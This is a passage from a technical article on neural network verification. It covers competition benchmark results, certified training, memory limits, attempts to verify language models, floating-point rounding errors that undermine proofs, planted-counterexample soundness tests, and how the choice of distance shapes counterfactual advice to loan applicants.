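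One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much the search contributes, because it runs a standard attack and then computes bounds with optimised slopes, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, so a simple attack is enough for most of them. It found only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982, which suggests that most proofs need something stronger than a single bound. Some of that difference must have other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes.

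### Results on eleven benchmarks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, ordered by the share of problems left unsolved, smallest first. The number of inputs includes only those that can vary in the problem.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0% |
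| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0% |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | up to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1% |
| cGAN (generated images) | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 5% |
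| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| Challenging Certified Training | every pixel | not listed | 27 | 11 | 37% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 39% |

Methods have become faster on ACAS Xu, a benchmark that checks ten properties on 45 networks. Early runs took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186 problems. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45.

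SAT ReLU encodes random 3-SAT formulas of up to 100 variables, much as in the previous section. Four tools solved every problem, but several others proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable cases. A network from a family that is hard in the worst case can therefore still be easy at this size. Dedicated satisfiability solvers handle random formulas with 100 variables easily.

Progress has been slower on the image benchmarks. In 2024, BICCOS proved 125 of the CIFAR-100 problems and 140 of the TinyImageNet ones. Two years later, α,β-CROWN, which includes BICCOS, proved 127 and 139. The two runs may have used different machines, but the results show no sign of a large improvement.

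### Why the number of inputs is a poor guide

The unsolved share does not rise consistently with the number of inputs, so input dimension alone does not decide how hard a problem is. TinyImageNet has three times as many inputs as CIFAR-100 but a smaller unsolved share. The Collins Aerospace problems have the most inputs in the competition, and four tools solved all six because each problem has a counterexample that the tools could find.

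Problems with few inputs are easier to solve because splitting the input ranges works well on them. The cGAN networks, some of which contain vision transformers, generate an image from five numbers and then evaluate it. Tools solved 20 of the 21 cGAN problems, although the largest network has 68 million parameters.

But verifiers can fail even on networks with few inputs. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark checks the stability of a drone controller with a network that has six inputs and only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems. PyRAT, third in the overall ranking, found 8 of the 12 counterexamples and proved none of the other 68 properties. The properties must hold throughout a ring-shaped region of the controller's states, rather than close to one given input. The time limit averages less than 30 seconds.

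### How far the inputs can move

A problem with thousands of inputs can be easy if each input can change only slightly. In MetaRoom, every pixel can vary, but only as much as it would if the camera moved by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. Few neurons are likely to change state over such a small range, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems.

On VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. This success is probably partly due to how few pixels can change in some of the problems, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528. If only one pixel can change, the search has almost nothing to split, however many parameters the network has. Each bound still takes longer to compute on a large network, and the time limit averages 20 minutes per problem.

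A larger change doesn't always make a problem harder, though, since the most difficult radii are those just below the decision distance.

### Unstable neurons

The effect of unstable neurons is hard to isolate, since a change to the network usually changes its decisions too. The ReluSplitter benchmark avoids this by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but its output stays the same. For example, an active neuron outputs its input z. The expression

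ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

also equals z, for any number c. If c lies within the range of z, both of the new neurons are unstable. The inputs, the property and the correct answer are the same as before, but the verifier has more to split.

The benchmark mixes original problems from older competitions with rewritten versions, and solvers get three times as long on the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems. NeuralSAT solved 90% and PyRAT 78%, although PyRAT solved every ACAS Xu problem in its original form. The ACAS Xu networks are only one of the benchmark's four sources, so the comparison is indirect.

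The type of nonlinear function also matters. The vision transformers have about 50 times fewer parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks and the same number of inputs, yet α,β-CROWN left nearly twice as large a share of the transformer problems unsolved. Transformers multiply internal values together and use softmax, which involves exponentials and division, and splitting can't make these operations exactly linear.

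### Training networks to be verifiable

Ordinary training minimises a network's errors on the training examples. Certified training also computes bounds over a box around each example, often by interval arithmetic, and adds a penalty if those bounds allow a wrong decision. This produces a network for which simple bounds are fairly tight, so verifying it later takes less computation.

Kaulen's proposal for the Challenging Certified Training benchmark includes a test of six such networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" networks have more neurons per layer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no change within the radius alters the decision.

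| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

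The four CIFAR-10 networks have the same inputs, but the share of timeouts differs by a factor of ten. Surprisingly, it is lowest at the larger radius. Each network was trained for its own radius, and training for 8/255 probably restricts the network much more, which makes it easier to verify but lowers its accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

The timeouts also make it impossible to say which of the first two networks is more robust. If every image that timed out were robust, the standard network would be robust on 72.6% of the images and the wide one on 74.6%. If none were, the figures would be 66.0% and 60.3%. Only a faster verifier or more computing time could settle the question.

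### How the choice of problems affects the results

Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the 60,000 images. In the competition, it failed to solve 37% of the problems taken from the same networks. Kaulen had selected ten images per network, including three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds and three that had needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The competition's time limit was also shorter, averaging six minutes.

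Other benchmarks filter their problems too. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that a basic CROWN bound can verify. For the vision transformers, the proposers also removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. The remaining images are hard to decide either way, so an unsolved share of 39% doesn't measure how often the verifier would fail on ordinary images.

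Without enough filtering, a benchmark can consist mostly of problems that can be solved without search. On a malware classification benchmark with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems this way. Kaulen, who also built SuperSimple, suggests that such benchmarks are of limited use for measuring further progress.

Although filtering makes the problems harder, the choice of networks makes them easier. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have only two or three layers with three attention heads each. They use batch normalisation, which is linear once training is over, in place of layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The object-detection benchmark replaces most of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one. Results on these benchmarks can't be carried over to the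 full-sized models that inspired them.

Removing counterexamples also means that a tool that wrongly reports a proof is unlikely to be caught. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best tool managed 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark provides no way to confirm them, so the table above uses α,β-CROWN's result.

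### Memory as a practical limit

Verifying a network takes far more memory than running it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this for α,β-CROWN on a small digit classifier. The network's weights took up 1.5 megabytes, but the search needed about 1.5 gigabytes with batches of 4,096 subproblems. Nearly all of that memory held the adjustable slopes, because each subproblem needs its own set for the network's neurons.

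Dividing the weights between two GPUs reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% when the verifier computed a single set of bounds for very wide networks, but saved no memory during branch-and-bound. Smaller batches do save memory there, but the search then processes fewer subproblems in parallel. With 512 subproblems at a time, the same search needed only 212 megabytes. A two-layer vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte.

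A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, so errors in the bounds can build up over many time steps. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best current solvers can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics found in applications such as autonomous vehicles.

### Language models

In 2026, the largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers, which are closer to language models in design. No verifier comes close to proving a property of a language model of this size for a whole region of inputs.

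The competition has a language benchmark, safeNLP, and two tools solved all 1,080 of its problems. But the network they verified has only one hidden layer of 128 neurons and takes 30 numbers as input. A separate language model turns each sentence into those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

Size is only one of the obstacles. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, but researchers have verified only parts of it. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that softmax and layer normalisation can't be encoded exactly in linear arithmetic, which rules out the usual MILP approach. The paper uses an exact solver on a toy ReLU network and bound propagation on a transformer. Because it has no exact answer for the transformer, it reports a certified radius as a lower bound and an attack's radius as an upper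 bound.

Such bounds can become useless after very few layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests 480 claims about attention in GPT-2's second layer, with a permitted change of 0.001. CROWN certified one claim (0.2%), while a method that tracks the dependence between values more closely certified 47.9%.

*BlockCert* (2025) certifies local Lipschitz bounds for selected parts of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and combines them with error estimates measured on sample inputs. The paper states explicitly that it gives no guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

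Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify tools used to interpret language models. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a model's internal state from a few features that people can label. They bound the largest difference between the reconstruction and the real state when synonyms replace words in the input. A binary search finds the smallest bound their verifier can prove, and an attack shows how large the difference can actually get.

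For an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that no value in the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1. The proven bounds were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that this was not just because the bounds were loose. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven bound by about 90% at one layer. The verifier also worked on interpretation tools for Llama 3.2, which has about a billion parameters.

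Ladner and Althoff's verifier is incomplete, like the bound propagation in the other projects, so it may fail to prove a true claim however long it runs. It also can't follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so they run sample sentences through the model and verify each layer on a region around the resulting states. A paraphrase outside the samples could therefore produce a state the proof doesn't cover. They propose to close this gap by proving that each block's outputs stay inside the region verified for the next block, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the verified region was still about five times too small for this.

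## What an exact answer guarantees

An exact search ends with a claim about a whole set of inputs, such as "no input within 0.2 of this one gets a different decision". The claim follows if the bounds are valid and the splits lose no inputs. To rely on it for a classifier in use, we need three more premises:

1. The bounds hold for the program that makes the decisions, as well as for the formula behind it.
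2. The verifier has no bugs that affect its answer.
3. The input space and the distance match what the user wants to know.

Rounding errors and bugs can make the claim false. A badly chosen distance leaves it true, but as the answer to a different question.

### Rounding in the program that runs

Computers round after almost every calculation, so a result can depend on the order of the steps. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot) gives the example of adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If a model approves totals above 0.6, a program that adds in the first order will approve this input and one that adds in the second will reject it, so a proof about the formula can't be right for both programs.

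The error can also be large. Suppose a network approves an input x if the following score is at least 0.5:

ReLU(x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶

For x from 0.75 to 1, the neuron is active, so the score equals x and the formula approves every input. But just above 10¹⁶, the 64-bit format can store only even whole numbers. The computer therefore rounds x + 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶, the score is 0, and the program rejects every input. A verifier can easily fail to detect this, because verifiers typically merge an active neuron with the next layer to save time, and merging this one cancels the two large constants and leaves only x.

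Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also break proofs about networks that nobody designed to fail. They took 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that MIPVerify had proved robust, and ran each network in five programs that calculate the same layers in different ways. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust.
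2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different decision.
3. Alter the pixels at random by up to 0.0000002, until rounding errors tip the decision.

This produced counterexamples to MIPVerify's proofs in 82 of 320 cases. One fast calculation method, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Errors like these are probably harmless when measuring the decision distance. The attack works on images whose decision distance is almost exactly the tested radius, so the proven distance is only slightly wrong. Looser bounds also provide some margin against these errors. CROWN, which doesn't branch, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones.

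An attacker who can design the network can do more damage. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN proves that the first score is always 0, while the second is fixed at 0.0000001. Rounding pushes the first score above the second in all five programs. Multiplying both scores by ten million makes them look ordinary. A company that accepts outside networks because they have a robustness proof could accept this one.

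In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and behave differently in different environments. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

Tree ensembles also add up scores, so their exact methods need numerical settings too. When Khouna and colleagues tested CPCF and OCEAN, they required the desired decision to lead by at least 10⁻⁷, whereas the original OCEAN required 10⁻⁴. Each search excludes any alternative with a smaller lead than required, even if it is the nearest one that changes the decision.

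### Outward rounding and other remedies

With outward rounding, a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example with 10¹⁶, x + 10¹⁶ then lies between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁶ + 2, and the score between 0 and 2. This range includes the program's result of 0, so the verifier no longer reports a proof.

If the verifier merges the layers first, however, it gets a range of 0.75 to 1 even with outward rounding, which is correct for the formula but wrong for the program. Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants have this weakness in general, and argue that bounding the program's real output takes far more computation. Jia and Rinard suggest specifying which implementations a verifier's results apply to.

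Outward rounding is also slow. Tsao and Talbot built JET, a GPU solver that uses it, and compared the solver with four verifiers on nine SAT ReLU problems, which encode logical formulas with known answers. They turned off the attacks that some verifiers run first and allowed five minutes per problem.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
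| JET, outward rounding | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| PyRAT, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT on a GPU, ordinary rounding | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN on a CPU, default search | 0 | 2 | 7 |

All four wrong answers were supposed proofs that no counterexample exists, for problems that have one. Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, although a bug could have the same effect. SAT ReLU is unusually sensitive to rounding because its counterexamples must consist entirely of exact zeros and ones, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction can rule them out. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems in the 2025 competition using attacks and a MILP solver.

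Jia and Rinard discuss three other remedies:

- **Claim slightly less than the proof.** A user could verify a radius of 0.1 and rely only on 0.09999. This gives no guarantee, because the rounding error may be larger than the allowance.
- **Calculate with exact fractions.** The verifier would have to do this at every step, and the result would apply only to a program that also calculates exactly. They knew of no deep-learning library that did.
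- **Restrict the network to coarse values.** If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and errors stay below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. Verification can then be both sound and complete, but researchers know less about training such networks.

### Testing verifiers on known answers

The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof is therefore not penalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

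In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Their benchmark tests for such errors with planted counterexamples. Planting one is difficult because most verifiers start with an attack, and if the attack finds the counterexample, the faulty proof never runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore train each network towards two conflicting goals. It must misclassify the planted input, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the input easier to find. It must also correctly classify the inputs that recent attacks have tried. They then remove every problem that a stronger attack can solve, and mix in problems with no planted counterexample so that developers can't assume a counterexample exists.

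The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

The 2025 competition included a version with 50 problems, all with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, and CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. On SAT ReLU, only SobolBox gave wrong answers, 33 in total. It tests sample inputs, and its developer calls its claims that no counterexample exists "high-confidence but unsound".

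Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. In the first scoring, a counterexample had to work exactly on the organisers' machine, and CORA earned 180 points for its 18 false proofs on SoundnessBench. The second scoring allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and CORA lost 2,700 points for the same proofs.

The tolerance also affected the results on CIFAR-100. A tool called NNV reported 190 proofs for the 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Exact scoring gave both tools points for these problems, and NNV won the benchmark. With the tolerance, NNV lost points for 19 of its proofs and finished last. One of NNV's methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

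Allowing a tolerance can make a true property count as false. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If the network's output for a counterexample missed the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still got full points, but no other tool could lose points because of it. Ladner and colleagues concede that the status of such borderline cases still depends on the program that runs the network.

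### Proofs that others can check

As explained earlier, anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier once, but checking that none exists takes a record of the search.

For the claim that the small network h from the earlier sections never reaches 0.75 for x from −1 to 1, the record would give the split at x = 0 and the linear bound for each half, 0.5x + 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.5x. A checker confirms that the two halves cover the range, that each bound lies above h on its half, and that neither bound exceeds 0.5 there. It doesn't have to find a good split or good slopes, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and using exact fractions is practical.

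The record needs an entry for every subproblem the search closed, which is about half the nodes in the search tree. Some of the β-CROWN searches described earlier averaged about 500,000 branches, so a checker would have to confirm hundreds of thousands of bounds for one image.

Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 verifier by Isac and colleagues that produces independently checkable proofs, but note that the method is specific to one verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list two more projects from 2025 and want the competition to require such proofs eventually. A checked proof would rule out most of the errors that SoundnessBench exposed, but not the failure in the 10¹⁶ example, where the proof is correct for the formula but the program computes something else.

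### When the distance decides the answer

Even if the proof is correct and the program behaves as the formula predicts, the answer still depends on how distance is measured. The lender's applicant from the section on tree ensembles has an income of 30 and savings of 4, in thousands of pounds. She can get approval by raising her income above 50, by raising her income above 40 and her savings above 6, or by raising her savings above 18. The table compares these changes under three versions of L1.

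| Distance | Income above 50 | Income above 40, savings above 6 | Savings above 18 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L1 | 20 | 12 | 14 | Both |
| Income counts double | 40 | 22 | 14 | Savings only |
| Each change divided by its typical spread (30 for income, 5 for savings) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 2.8 | Income only |

Each of the three is the proven optimum under one of the distances. The search can't tell the lender which distance to use.

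The input space matters just as much. Suppose another model approves anyone with more than 15 full years of employment, and the applicant is 24 and has worked for three years. If age can be anything from 18 to 100 and employment anything from 0 to 50, the nearest alternative is a 24-year-old with 16 years of employment, at distance 13. Both values are within their limits, but no applicant could have both, because that person would have started work at the age of eight.

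If we add a rule that nobody starts work before age 16, the nearest alternative is a 32-year-old with 16 years of employment, at distance 21. Such people exist, but our applicant can't become one, because she would need 13 more years of work in eight years. The nearest alternative she can reach by staying in work is at age 37, at distance 26. In the tests described earlier, between 18% and 96% of nearest alternatives met a plausibility constraint even when the search didn't require it. Requiring it here would not necessarily help, because an alternative can resemble real people without being someone this applicant could become.

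Impossible inputs make bad advice, but they don't invalidate a robustness proof. Removing them cannot reduce the decision distance, so 13 is still a valid lower bound. Leaving out inputs that can occur is more dangerous. In the safeNLP benchmark, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, each box is the smallest one that contains a set of computer-generated variations on a sentence. The proof does not cover a user's wording that falls outside the box.

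### Explicit and equal treatment

A defender of exact methods can reply that every method needs a distance and an input space, and that an exact method at least makes them explicit and applies them equally to everyone. Khouna and colleagues note that a heuristic's errors can vary from one applicant to the next, which supports part of this argument.

Once a lender has fixed the distance formula and the permitted changes, a regulator can run a different exact solver and should get the same minimum distance, within numerical tolerance. A heuristic can use the same formula, but its answer also depends on where it starts and when it stops.

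Plain L1 distance is less convincing as a measure of effort for the people affected. Suppose two applicants have the same income and savings, but one can take on extra shifts and the other cares for a young child. Both get the same advice and the same distance under plain L1, even though earning an extra £10,000 would be much harder for one than the other. The lender could give each applicant personal weights, but it would then no longer be using the same distance measure for everyone.

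Stating a choice openly also doesn't make it suitable. Khouna and colleagues left out an earlier study's limits on changes to personal attributes so that they could test all the solvers on the same problem. That is reasonable for comparing speed, but a lender who copied the setup could give applicants optimal advice they can't follow.

An exact solver finds the smallest distance, but more than one change can have that distance. If the lender's savings threshold were 16 instead of 18, raising savings alone would give a distance of 12, the same as raising both income and savings. The solver could return either change, so two applicants with identical forms might get different recommendations unless the lender also specifies how to break ties.
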